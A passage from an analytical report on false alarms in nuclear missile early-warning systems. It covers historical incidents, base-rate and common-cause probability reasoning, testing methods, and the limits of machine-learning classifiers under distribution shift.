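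| Radar track at Mount Hebo, October 1979 | Unsettled, perhaps a falling rocket body | Old radar near retirement | No confirmation from a second radar, and no impact | Replacement radar |
| Test data, November 1979 | Internal fault | Computers new that year | No launches in the sensor data | Separate test centre |
| Soviet training launch, March 1980 | Harmless missiles | Computers about a year old | A longer track, leading to Kamchatka | None known |
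| Failed chip, June 1980 | Internal fault | Computers about a year old | Nothing in the sensor data, and displays that disagreed | New line-check message and error checks |
| Probably sunlight on clouds, 1983 | Natural | Nine months after formal acceptance | Few missiles, and no launch in the images | Filters and a second viewing angle |
| Norwegian research rocket, 1995 | Harmless rocket | Long in service | A track leading away from Russia | New notification procedures, by one account |

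New equipment was at fault in four of the eight cases: the Moon alarm, the two internal faults and the Soviet alarm of 1983. During the 1979 and 1980 alarms, NORAD officers were relying on a computer system that its engineers had not finished, as officers at Thule had in 1960. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the NORAD system was conceived in 1968 and came on line in 1979, but in 1981 GAO did not expect it to reach initial operational capability until November of that year.

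The older systems were still vulnerable to events unlike any they had detected. The 1967 burst was the strongest anyone had recorded, and the 1995 rocket was the largest Norway had launched. Eight cases are too few to calculate how quickly false alarms decline as a system ages, especially since these are only the cases that became public.

The cases also differ in how officers recognised the error. In four, the decisive evidence came from a separate source: solar observatories, another radar, or sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. In the other four, officers mostly relied on further information from the system that had raised the alarm. That worked, but the error would have been harder to recognise if the fault had corrupted this information too.

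### Which causes could engineers have predicted?

Engineers could have calculated years in advance when the Moon would rise at Thule and when the Sun, an Oko satellite and a US missile field would line up. Nobody can forecast clouds that far ahead, but high cloud is common, so designers should assume that it will eventually coincide with the alignment.

Such reflections also occur away from the equinoxes. Forden's blog post *SBIRS* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008) discusses a US warning satellite's image of a rocket launch from California in November 2006. The Sun, the Earth and the satellite were almost in line, and low clouds near the Earth's edge looked much brighter than clouds in another image taken at local noon. The image exaggerates the effect because it combines several minutes of observations, but it still makes the sunlight explanation for 1983 more plausible because it shows that a working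 satellite can record this kind of reflection.

Nobody can predict when a solar radio burst will happen, so operators depend on live reports. Designers can still use past measurements to find out how strong bursts get and how much range a radar would lose.

Engineers could not have predicted when the chip would fail either, but they could still have asked what would happen if any single digit in the line-check message were wrong. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) calls it "a grave oversight" to have sent such critical data without standard error checks.

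Combinations of events are the hardest to foresee. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile that would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, they were running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. The radars that should have provided a check were not operating. The operators had no notice of the satellite because the facility that normally supplied such notices had been given other work during the crisis. NORAD recognised that the alarm was false when no explosion followed.

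Engineers knew about test tapes, satellites and radar outages, so a list of hazards could have included each of them. Combinations are harder to list, because thirty conditions form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. The conditions are also not always independent. The crisis of 1962 stopped the notice about the satellite and also gave officers more reason to believe the alarm.

### How often is a detection real?

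An invented example shows how much the rarity of attacks matters. Suppose that a nuclear attack happens on average once in 1,000 years and that the warning system detects 78 possible threats a year, the number of conference calls about such detections that Hart and Goldwater counted for 1979. Over 1,000 years, officers would evaluate about 78,000 detections, of which one would be of a real attack.

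Now add a second sensor, which always confirms a real attack and falsely agrees with the first sensor once in 1,000 times. Over the same period it would confirm the real attack and 78 false detections. The chance that a doubly confirmed detection is real is therefore:

1 / (1 + 78,000 / 1,000) = 1/79, or about 1.3%

The second sensor reduces false detections from 78 a year to about one every 13 years, but almost 99% of the detections that pass both sensors are still false. With a third independent sensor of the same quality, about 93% of the detections that pass all three would be real.

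People easily confuse a sensor's accuracy with the chance that its alarm is true. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) gives an example from the search for extraterrestrial signals. An algorithm examines a million radio signals, ten of them artificial, and classifies each kind correctly 99.9% of the time. It flags about ten artificial signals and 1,000 natural ones, so only about 1% of the flagged signals are artificial. Someone who ignored the base rate of ten in a million would put that share at 99.9%. The same confusion may partly explain the appeal of the "99.9% certain" figure in retellings of the Moon alarm.

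The missile example depends on several assumptions:

- The attack rate of one in 1,000 years is invented. There has never been a nuclear missile attack from which to estimate it.
- The 78 detections are one year's figure. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use annual counts from 1977 to 1983 that range from 43 to 255. With those figures, the result would vary between about 2.3% and 0.4%.
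- Every detection counts as equally convincing. In practice, hundreds of launches in a plausible pattern are stronger evidence of an attack than one odd heat signal.
- Both sensors detect every real attack, and their false detections are independent.

The example also assumes that none of the false detections involved a missile. Some of the 78 were probably real launches not aimed at North America, and a second sensor would correctly confirm those.

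The base rate can change too. Suppose that during one very tense week the chance of an attack is one in 1,000, and that the system produces 1.5 false detections, about the weekly average for 1979. A doubly confirmed detection would then be real about 40% of the time, so the same evidence would deserve much more weight even though the sensors are no better. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models this kind of decision for an intelligence analyst, who must combine prior probabilities with signals that may be independent or correlated, and consider how much time a response needs.

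According to Blair, NORAD once handled the crisis case much more crudely. In his account, which Barrett and colleagues quote in their paper's *Appendix and Supplement*, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence might already count as one of the two, so one false detection could be enough. With the numbers for the tense week, a detection by one sensor would be real less than 0.1% of the time. Intelligence about a crisis should make officers take a detection more seriously, but it should not count as a detection itself because it is not an observation of a missile.

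Blair also wrote that NORAD was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. The rule had some logic, since sabotage or jamming might have caused the failure. But under such a rule, a solar burst like the one in 1967 could have counted as evidence of an attack when officers were most inclined to expect one.

### When two sensors share a cause

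The 1.3% calculation depends most on the assumption of independence. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) write in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* that a common-cause failure involves both a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism". The coupling mechanism is whatever exposes all the components to the cause. In 1967 the cause was the solar burst, and the three radars were coupled because they used the same frequency and were all in daylight.

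Suppose that a share c of false detections comes from causes that mislead both sensors. The chance of false agreement is then:

c + (1 − c) / 1,000

Even a small c makes a large difference to the earlier example.

| Share of false detections that mislead both sensors | False confirmations | Chance that a doubly confirmed detection is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One in 13 years | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | One in 6 years | 0.6% |
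| 1% | Almost one a year | 0.12% |
| 10% | About eight a year | 0.013% |

A better second sensor does little to solve this. If c is 1% and engineers reduce the rate of independent false agreement from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the last figure rises only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Nearly all the remaining false confirmations come from the shared cause. To reduce them, engineers have to find that cause or remove the coupling.

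No one has published a measurement of c for missile warning, but figures exist for equipment failures at US nuclear power plants. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that when one of a pair of motor-driven pumps fails to start, the same cause stops both about 1.1% of the time. For failures with environmental causes, such as heat, vibration or debris, the figure is about 3.5%.

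These figures do not transfer directly to early warning systems, because two similar pumps in one plant have much more in common than a satellite and a radar, and failing to start is a different kind of failure from a false alarm. But the figures make it hard to assume that c is zero, particularly where different sensors send their data through the same computer.

The danger of assuming that failures are independent became clear on 24 November 1961, when Strategic Air Command lost contact with the Thule radar. Its staff tried to call NORAD, but that line was dead too. Because the lines were supposed to be separate, an attack seemed more likely than a simultaneous breakdown, and Strategic Air Command alerted its bomber crews. A bomber circling near Thule then radioed the station and confirmed that it was unharmed.

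All the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a failed switch and says the telephone company AT&T had assured the government that the circuits were redundant. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* attributes the breakdown to an overheated motor there. Either way, an ordinary breakdown looked like evidence of an attack because people wrongly believed the lines were independent.

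Borning gives another example, a 1975 cable tray fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that disabled many of the plant's redundant safety systems. He advises scepticism towards any very low failure probability calculated by multiplying the failure probabilities of supposedly independent systems.

Requiring agreement can still work very well when independence is plausible. *SNEWS*, a description of a network that warns astronomers of exploding stars, sets a target of no more than one false alarm a century. Each detector may give a false alarm once a week. If a warning requires alarms from two detectors within ten seconds of each other, a single pair would trigger one by chance about once in 580 years. With four detectors, any two of which can trigger the warning, the interval falls to just under a century, so the network would need a stricter rule. The designers state that their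 calculation assumes uncorrelated alarms, and they were investigating correlated ones separately. Missile warning systems also need an investigation of correlated alarms, which is harder than the calculation for uncorrelated ones.

### How much a quiet period proves

A system that has run without a false alarm may be reliable, or it may not have run for long enough. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how much risk remains possible. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

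p ≈ 3 / n

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* illustrates the problem using the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors. After 100 patients, none has had a cardiac arrest, but by the rule of three, the true risk could still be as high as about 3%.

If a warning system has run for 300 days without a false alarm, the upper limit on its false alarm rate is 1% a day, or more than three a year. To show with the same confidence that false alarms happen less than once a decade, engineers would need about 30 years without one, and to show that they happen less than once a century, about 300 years.

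These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that every day is an equally good test. A fault that appears only at an equinox can be tested only twice a year. Any 300 consecutive days include at least one equinox, but they can miss the autumn one, and 300 test days spread over several years might include none. After two equinoxes without an alarm, the rule of three is too rough to use, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 78% on the chance of an alarm at each equinox. After ten years, or 20 equinoxes, the limit is still 14%.

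Of these cases, the Moon alarm was the easiest to catch in testing, because even a short trial at Thule would have included many moonrises. Engineers should therefore count how often the condition they are worried about occurred during a test, as well as how many days the test lasted.

Safer systems also produce less evidence for estimating the remaining risk. Ma and colleagues report that US nuclear plants recorded about 33 common-cause failures a year from 1997 to 2001 and about three a year from 2017 to 2020.

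Barrett and colleagues face an extreme version of this problem in estimating the risk of an accidental nuclear war. They need the probability that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm that had reached the highest level. They start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the one relevant peacetime case they count, the Norwegian rocket, in which Russia did not launch. Their average estimate is then one in three.

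This is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it provides very little information about Russian or American leaders. Most of the estimate comes from the starting assumption, and it is disputed whether the 1995 alarm reached Yeltsin while the rocket was in flight. The model's median estimate for the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The width of that range is probably the most informative part of the result, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give the exact outputs less weight than the ranges and trends.

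### Testing for rare conditions

Engineers can do better than wait for a false alarm, but each method has limits.

Engineers can calculate when the Sun or Moon will be in each sensor's view, when level cloud could reflect sunlight towards it, and which known satellites will pass. These calculations take little work and would probably have exposed the problem with the Moon that caused the 1960 BMEWS alarm. However, they cover only the hazards that someone thinks to include. Borning points out that even a mathematical proof that the BMEWS software met its specification would not have prevented the alarm, because nobody had considered the Moon when writing the specification.

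Ordinary testing has the same weakness. Hart and Goldwater report that a contractor audited NORAD's software after the 1980 alarms and found that engineers could trace its requirements through to the test plans. Such tracing helps ensure that engineers test every written requirement, but it cannot reveal a missing one.

A list of dangerous times also leaves open what to do when they come. If operators raise the detection threshold whenever the Sun is badly placed, an attacker can calculate those times and attack then. It is safer to warn the operators and have them rely more on a sensor with a different view.

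A computer can simulate thousands of equinoxes in a day, with different clouds, satellite positions and equipment failures. Simulation is also the most practical way to look for dangerous combinations of these conditions, because the computer can choose them at random. But the simulated clouds and radars behave as the programmers think real ones do. If the programmers do not know that a cloud can reflect light like a mirror, running the simulation more times will not reveal it.

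Building a trustworthy simulation is still difficult. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, reported for fiscal year 2025 that the US missile defence system still needed an adequate set of accredited simulations with well-understood limitations. This was one of five main challenges it listed, all unchanged from the year before. Unlike early warning, missile defence also has to destroy the missiles, but both need simulations of a realistic attack and background.

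Engineers can feed recordings of real sunlight, aurora, meteors or solar noise into the system and see whether it reports missiles. The recordings may contain effects that no programmer would have thought to simulate. Engineers can also overlap two recordings, or add a simulated missile to check that a new filter has not made the system miss real ones.

Recorded data have to enter the system as close to the sensor as possible. A recording that starts as a finished track tests the displays and the officers, but not the software that decides whether something is a missile. Recordings from an old sensor may be a poor guide to a new one that detects different wavelengths or finer detail. The rarest events have the fewest recordings. A trained model may also do well on recordings that resemble its training data and fail on others.

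Injected data can also cause the error they are meant to prevent, as happened at NORAD in November 1979, so such tests need a computer with no connection to the live system. NORAD's separate centre began limited operation on 29 September 1980. Hart and Goldwater noted that approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months had taken less than two months, so the earlier delay had more to do with priorities than technical difficulty.

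Engineers can also run a new system alongside the old one before officers rely on it. The new system receives live sensor data, but its warnings go only to engineers, while officers continue to use the old system. Of these methods, only this one can reveal natural conditions that nobody has imagined or recorded. It would have suited the radar at Thule well, which was sending its results to NORAD as warnings while still under test.

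A year of testing would be a sensible minimum for a new satellite system because it would cover both equinoxes and both solstices, but it would not cover the Sun's activity cycle of about 11 years. Some faults also take more than a year to appear, even without a natural cause. Borning describes how the ARPANET, a computer network designed so that no single hardware fault could bring it down, ran for several years before such a fault brought it down in October 1980.

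The trial system must also have the same view and run the same software as the final one. The Oko satellites flew for ten years before acceptance, but much of that time was of limited use because for most of it they could not watch the operational US missile fields. Changes to the software also weaken the evidence from a trial. Borning cites an estimate that 20 to 50% of program fixes introduce a new error.

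One such fix delayed the first launch of the US space shuttle by creating a one-in-67 chance that the shuttle's redundant computers would be out of step when switched on. Twenty successful starts would have been poor evidence against this fault, because even with the fault present they would happen 74% of the time. By the rule of three, engineers would have needed about 200 successful starts in a row to rule it out with 95% confidence.

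A trial in which the system has no authority to act also cannot show how it performs in a crisis or during an attack. Borning notes that routine operation soon exposes a problem like the rising Moon, but only repeated periods of high alert could fully test a nuclear command system. Nobody should want such alerts for the sake of a test. Exercises can reproduce some of the workload, but not the fear or the behaviour of an opponent who is also on alert.

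A second sensor can help even when nobody has identified the cause of a false alarm in advance. It should differ from the first in whatever might mislead both, such as physical principle, viewing angle, location or software. In his post on the 2006 image, Forden recommends observing each launch from at least two satellites, partly because a system that watches the Earth for years "is bound to see" unexpected phenomena. He thinks frequent images also help, since a reflection would have to move like a missile from one image to the next, but he would not rely on them alone.

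Adding sensors also requires more software to combine their data, and that software can become a new common cause of failure. The shuttle's timing problem arose because it had several computers to synchronise. Separate sensors are most useful if officers can still see each one's data directly.

### Repairs after the last failure

None of these methods prevented the alarms in the table, and most repairs came afterwards. Forden argues that officials solved the "last problem" each time. After test data caused the November 1979 alarm, the Defense Department built a separate facility, but the failed chip caused another alarm seven months later. He writes that US officials repeatedly said their measures would prevent future false alarms.

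Hart and Goldwater, however, wrote in 1980 that there was no guarantee against future false alarms and that "they will occur". GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony to Congress in September 1985, states that NORAD had addressed the problems behind the false reports but that false events had continued.

Forden's criticism is fair, and it resembles Sagan's view that complex systems keep failing in new ways. Repairing the last problem is still worthwhile, but it does not show that the whole system is safe. After engineers changed the radar's frequency, the Moon caused no more alarms. Without that change, it could have caused another whenever it rose.

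Some repairs protect against more than the fault that prompted them. An error-detecting code can catch a corrupted message whether a chip, a cable or a program corrupted it. Requiring officers to compare NORAD's display with direct sensor data protects against an even wider range of faults, because the comparison can expose an error before anyone knows its cause.

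## Machine learning in missile warning

Most of the repairs after the false alarms of 1980 used rules written by engineers. With machine learning, software works out its own rules from examples. Armed forces and contractors are developing it for missile warning, mainly so that operators have fewer harmless signals to examine. It could also help prevent false alarms with natural causes, provided that what the software learned from old recordings still holds when the Sun, the clouds or the sensors change.

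### The tasks and their progress

| Task | What the software works out | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying an infrared signal | Whether a heat source is a missile, and of which type | Signature comparison long in use, learned versions in research |
| Rejecting false tracks | Whether a series of detections comes from a missile | Developed for US satellites, use not publicly confirmed |
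| Combining sensors | Which satellite, radar and intelligence data belong together | US request for proposals, Chinese research |
| Spotting a faulty sensor | Whether equipment is behaving abnormally | In use for satellite maintenance, proposed for checking warnings |
| Summarising a situation | What officers should see first | Research prototypes and proposals |

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an overview for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. US warning satellites already worked roughly this way in 1980, as Hart and Goldwater described. AI would add a model that learns from recordings which differences matter.

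The best evidence of actual use is for fault detection. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that gave more than a year's warning of a failing satellite component, where traditional monitoring would have given only months. The company reports only this one success and doesn't state how often the tool raises false warnings. Agahi proposes a harder use, recognising during an alarm that the warning comes from a faulty sensor.

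*Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* presents a prototype dashboard that summarizes infrared satellite data. It combines a classifier, a filter for false data, a tool for comparing a track with earlier ones, and a system that recommends data to look at. The researchers trained the prototype on synthetic data and evaluated it with six Space Force satellite operators. A test of that size can show whether the dashboard is usable, but it is too small to measure how often the dashboard would mislead operators in service.

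On 23 September 2025 a Space Force squadron at Buckley accepted part of FORGE, a new ground software system that will process data from existing and future warning satellites. Space Operations Command said it improved speed and accuracy, and Space Systems Command, which buys the equipment, said it improved sensor processing. Software without learned models can also bring such gains, so the announcements do not show whether FORGE uses them.

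### Northrop Grumman's false-track software

The best-documented project is Northrop Grumman's False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. A false track is a series of detections that the computer links into one object when there is no missile. Most false tracks never become false alarms because operators reject them first. In the Space Force article *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, Sodders (2023) reports that personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, and that about 1,200 were false for every real one.

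That would mean only about five real events a month, whereas Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a single uneventful shift at Buckley. The two counts are probably based on different definitions of an event. The ratio of 1,200 to one is therefore uncertain but still useful for rough calculations.

The software classifies each track as real or false in real time by examining dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 tracks, it could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page reports a 70% reduction, based on archived tracks from the Space-Based Infrared System. With Sodders's ratio, an 80% cut would still leave about 240 false tracks for every real one.

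Accounts differ on what happens to a track that the software rejects. Sodders describes reducing the number of false events that operators see. But John Stengel of Northrop told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, in January 2024 that the system would mark a track as probably not a missile and still present it to the operator. Showing every track saves the operator less work but gives them a chance to catch a real missile that the software has misjudged.

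The Space Force expected to accept the software by March 2025, but neither it nor Northrop seems to have announced the acceptance. In November 2026 Agahi still relied on the 2024 news report and wrote of what the software could do "if successful". The Space Force publishes little about how it processes warnings, so it may be using the software without saying so.

The strength of the claim that the study lost no real events depends on how many it contained, which Sodders does not give. If the 100,000 tracks had the same mix as in daily operations, only about 83 were real, and by the rule of three the software could still discard up to 3.6% of real events. The researchers may have included many more real tracks, which would lower that limit.

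The 80% may also be mostly easy cases. At 6,500 tracks a month, the software would remove about 62,000 false tracks a year. But an alarm like the one in 1983 comes from the few tracks that look most like missiles, and the software could remove 62,000 others without removing any of these. The result is good evidence that the software would reduce operators' workload, but much weaker evidence that it would prevent serious false alarms.

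### The Pentagon's plan for combining sensors

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, was seeking software to combine data on space and missile threats (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Defense News). DIU's request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, set a deadline of 24 September for proposals.

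The software must merge satellite imagery, radar, video and classified intelligence reports. It has to display results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. It must show its reasoning, attach a confidence score and record which data each result came from. Its alerts could go to an analyst, to a person who supervises an automated process, or directly into an automated process.

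The project description does not mention nuclear weapons. Much of it would suit missile defence, where seconds matter and a wasted interceptor does far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. Peck also writes that DIU wants an open-source system, but the request specifies open standards, which let other systems connect to the software without making its code public.

DIU requires companies to document their training and test data. But it lists the ability to validate a model on representative operational cases as an optional strength of a proposal, along with synthetic data and automated retraining. This validation should be required for a warning system. Engineers would also have to repeat it after each retraining, because a retrained model can make different mistakes.

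### Chinese research on false alarms

Chinese military researchers have published several studies of false alarms in infrared warning satellites. *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2020) states that false alarms seriously reduce the effectiveness of the whole warning system. *Radiation characteristics analysis of space false alarm sources* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2019) examines the radiation from objects in space that can cause false alarms, so that later systems could identify the source of an alarm.

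Richter and Tom survey this work in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. One method they describe combines several scans and looks for a target only where its earlier movement predicts it should be. Random noise rarely appears in the predicted place several times in a row, so the method should reject it well. The method would probably be less effective against a steady reflection of the Sun, which can persist from one scan to the next.

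Richter and Tom worry about a different line of research, in which machine learning merges measurements from several sensors into one assessment. They argue that this can weaken dual phenomenology, because officers may no longer be able to tell whether satellites and radars detected an attack separately.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the satellite data favour an attack by 10,000 to one, while the radars, which should have detected something by now, count against it by 10 to one. A program that treats the two as independent will combine them into odds of 1,000 to one in favour. An officer who sees only the combined figure may believe that the attack is confirmed. Seeing both results would make it obvious that the radars had not confirmed it.

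Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks dual phenomenology safeguards and hopes to reduce false alarms through technology without slowing its response. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers worried mainly about missed detections. This is thin evidence for a conclusion about nuclear procedures, because engineers naturally publish technical solutions and a government has little reason to publish its rules for confirming an attack. Richter and Tom say the question is difficult to judge with high confidence.

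Richter and Tom also report signs of caution, including a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper in which an expert used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. Software can also combine data without hiding the separate results. China could run a separate assessment for each type of sensor, which Richter and Tom would count as evidence of a safeguard.

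### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, such as "missile" or "not a missile". Engineers typically build one as follows:

1. They collect recorded tracks and label each as a missile or something else.
2. They describe each track in numbers, such as brightness, speed and altitude.
3. They set some recordings aside for testing. All the data from one launch must go to the same side, or the test will contain near-copies of the training examples.
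4. The model starts with arbitrary weights for these numbers and calculates a probability that each training track is a missile.
5. A formula measures the error. A common one is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If p is 0.9, the error is about 0.1. If p is 0.01, it is 4.6, so confident mistakes count most.
6. The computer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total error, and repeats this many times.
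7. Engineers choose the probability above which the system will report a missile. They then measure false alarms and missed detections on the recordings they set aside.

The model learns whatever separates the two groups in the training data, whether or not it has anything to do with missiles.

Collecting training examples is the hardest step in applying machine learning to missile warning. Developers have no nuclear attack to learn from and may have only a few recorded launches of a new long-range missile. Stengel said developers have to add new weapons to the training examples as countries introduce them, so a model is likely to be weakest on the newest missiles. The labels can also be wrong. If operators dismissed a real launch as noise, a model trained on their records will learn to dismiss similar launches.

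Simulation can supply some of the missing examples. In *Research on simulation of earth background radiation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2019) calculated the radiation from the Earth's surface for every pixel of a simulated satellite image, partly to support work on recognising targets. But a model trained on simulated images will miss any effects that the programmers left out, and it may learn quirks of the simulation, such as clouds that are too smooth.

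Changing sensors also makes old recordings less useful. Northrop's software was trained on data from satellites in high orbits, so it may not handle data from the new low-orbit satellites well.

### When sunlight on cloud looks like a missile

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. Natural backgrounds shift with the season and the viewing angle even if the sensor stays the same. For example, reflections probably caused the 1983 alarm when a low Sun lined up with a satellite and high cloud.

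Suppose a model receives two measurements of each bright spot, its brightness x and its movement y. In the training data, background spots scatter around 0 on both. Missiles scatter around 4 for brightness and 3 for movement. All the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and there are 1,200 background spots for every missile. With enough data, training would produce approximately this rule:

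score = 4x + 3y − 19.6

probability of a missile = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

| Spot | Brightness | Movement | Model's probability of a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical background | 0 | 0 | About 3 in a billion |
| Typical missile | 4 | 3 | 99.6% |
| Sunlight on cloud | 6 | 0 | 98.8% |
| Brighter sunlight on cloud | 7 | 0 | 99.98% |

This model works very well on data like its training data. About 99% of the spots to which it gives a probability of 99% are missiles. But suppose engineers recorded the training data in summer, when the satellite never detected a direct reflection of the Sun. A spot with a brightness of 6 in those recordings was almost always a missile. Near the equinox, the satellite detects five reflections of that brightness, and the model wrongly reports five launches, each with a probability of 98.8%.

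The model is even more confident about the brighter reflection, although that reflection resembles the training data less. The probability depends on how far a spot lies beyond the line separating the two groups, and that distance can keep growing well past the range of the engineers' examples.

All five reports have the same cause, so combining them as if they were independent would make the error worse. If each had a 1.2% chance of being wrong, this method would give a meaningless one-in-four-billion chance that all five were wrong.

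The base rate can also differ between training and service, because engineers often train on equal numbers of each category when one is rare. In this example, that would change the constant in the score from −19.6 to −12.5, and a spot with a brightness of 3 and a movement of 1 would get a probability of 92% instead of 1%. The model would separate missiles from background just as well, but its probabilities would be far too high in service unless engineers corrected them. Even a correct probability would be for a missile launch, and launches are much more common than nuclear attacks.

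### Recognising unfamiliar signals

Engineers can add a second program that checks whether an input resembles the training data at all. A simple version measures how far a spot lies from the average of each group. The first reflection in the table is closest to the average missile, at a distance of:

√((6 − 4)² + (0 − 3)²) = 3.6

Only about 0.15% of the missiles in the training data lie that far from their average. If engineers set the system to flag every spot more than 3 away from both averages as unfamiliar, it will flag this reflection even though the classifier gives it a 98.8% probability of being a missile.

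The check also flags about 1.1% of ordinary spots, which at 6,500 tracks a month would give operators roughly 70 extra cases to examine. Because the check would also flag a new type of missile, software should never treat an unfamiliar signal as harmless. It should pass the signal to a person and show why it is unusual.

The check works only if the measurements distinguish the natural phenomenon from a missile. Suppose clouds reflect sunlight one after another as the Sun moves, and the tracking software links the reflections into a single object with a movement of 2. This object lies 2.2 from the average missile, so the check would accept it, and the classifier would give it a 99.997% probability of being a missile. Engineers would need another measurement, such as brightness in a second infrared band or a view from another satellite, to detect the error.

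### Experiments under changed conditions

Data from missile-warning satellites are mostly secret, so public experiments use other infrared targets. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained the same neural network separately on different collections of thermal images of drones, then tested each detector on all the collections.

The largest collection, CST Anti-UAV, had about 124,000 training images and 70,000 test images. Only 3% of detections were false for a detector trained and tested on it, but it missed 54% of the drones. For detectors trained on other collections, up to 76% of detections on the same test images were false.

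Transfer in the opposite direction was worse. The detector trained on CST missed 99.9% of the drones in LRDDv3, a collection of false-colour images taken from a flying drone, and almost 98% of its few detections were false. Another detector gave no false alarms on LRDDv3, but only because it detected almost nothing. A low false-alarm rate under new conditions can therefore mean that a detector is missing its targets.

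The training data mattered much more than the design of the network. Lenhard and colleagues scored each detector from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines missed and false detections. On the CST test images, seven networks of different sizes and designs, all trained on CST, scored between 0.65 and 0.76. When the researchers kept the same network and changed only the training data, the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.75.

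Some of the errors would matter in missile warning too. The detectors repeatedly mistook aircraft for drones. In one example, text the camera had printed on the image caused false detections. Two cameras recorded the same flights, but a detector trained on the first camera's images scored 0.46 on the second's, compared with 0.69 for a detector trained on the second's. A detector trained on the second camera's images did almost as well on the first's as one trained on the first's. The detector trained on CST missed 65% of drones whose temperature was close to the background's, compared with 38% of other drones.

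Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, tested 14 learned detectors on three collections of infrared images with small targets. They measured false alarms as the number of wrongly marked pixels per million. These are the results for three detectors trained on a collection called IRSTD1k:

| Detector | IRSTD1k (familiar) | SIRST (unfamiliar) | NUDT (unfamiliar) |
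|---|---|---|---|
| DNANet | 13.9 | 3.8 | 121.2 |
| MSHNet | 11.5 | 11.9 | 65.6 |
| AGPCNet | 15.4 | 2.6 | 40.7 |

In the test images, DNANet's results correspond to about one false-alarm pixel per image on familiar data and eight on NUDT. All 14 detectors produced more false-alarm pixels on NUDT than on IRSTD1k, from 1.2 to almost 9 times as many, but six produced fewer on SIRST than on IRSTD1k. An engineer who had tested one of those six only on SIRST would have concluded that it coped well with new conditions.

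Researchers are trying to reduce this weakness. *Ivan-ISTD* (2025) introduces a benchmark whose training and test images deliberately come from different conditions. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) presents a detector designed for unfamiliar conditions and reports that it prevented more than half of the false alarms. The paper also reports that training methods designed for a single set of conditions did not improve results under new conditions and could make them worse.

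None of these error rates apply directly to missile warning, because a rocket motor is much hotter than a drone and a warning system can track it over many images. But the training process is similar, so a missile-warning model could well have the same weakness, and developers should have to show that it does not.

### The case for learned models

Fixed rules also fail when conditions change. An engineer who never considered reflections from level cloud would not write a rule against them. Once recordings of such reflections exist, a learned model can combine many features in ways that are hard to write as rules. The results for Northrop's software suggest that this approach works for common false tracks.

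Satellites that look for wildfires face a similar problem with sunlight. According to *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026), operational systems find spots hotter than their surroundings, then apply fixed rules to remove reflections and hot ground. The researchers built a learned detector smaller than a megabyte so that it can run on the satellite. They report competitive performance, which shows that the approach is practical but not that it handles reflections better.

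The evidence for combining machine learning with physics is stronger. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025) reports that false signals had until then prevented fully automatic detection of gas leaks from above. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) describes a system that uses a learned model to suggest possible plumes and checks them with a physical model of how the gas absorbs light. The combination did far better than machine learning alone and, in two years of data, found 157 methane sources that earlier work had missed.

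A missile-warning system could do something similar by checking whether a suspected missile accelerates like a rocket. The Moon alarm at Thule shows one limit of such checks. A test of the object's path still let some false alarms through, probably because the measured distances were wrong. The check is most useful if it relies on measurements that the natural signal has not distorted.

Learned models can also help detect faults inside the system. In June 1980, a program trained on NORAD's normal messages could have flagged the random jumps in the number of missiles, though an error-detecting code would have been a simpler safeguard. Learning is more useful for gradual faults that no obvious rule would catch, such as a slow drift in a sensor's background readings.

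### Evidence for a gain in rare conditions

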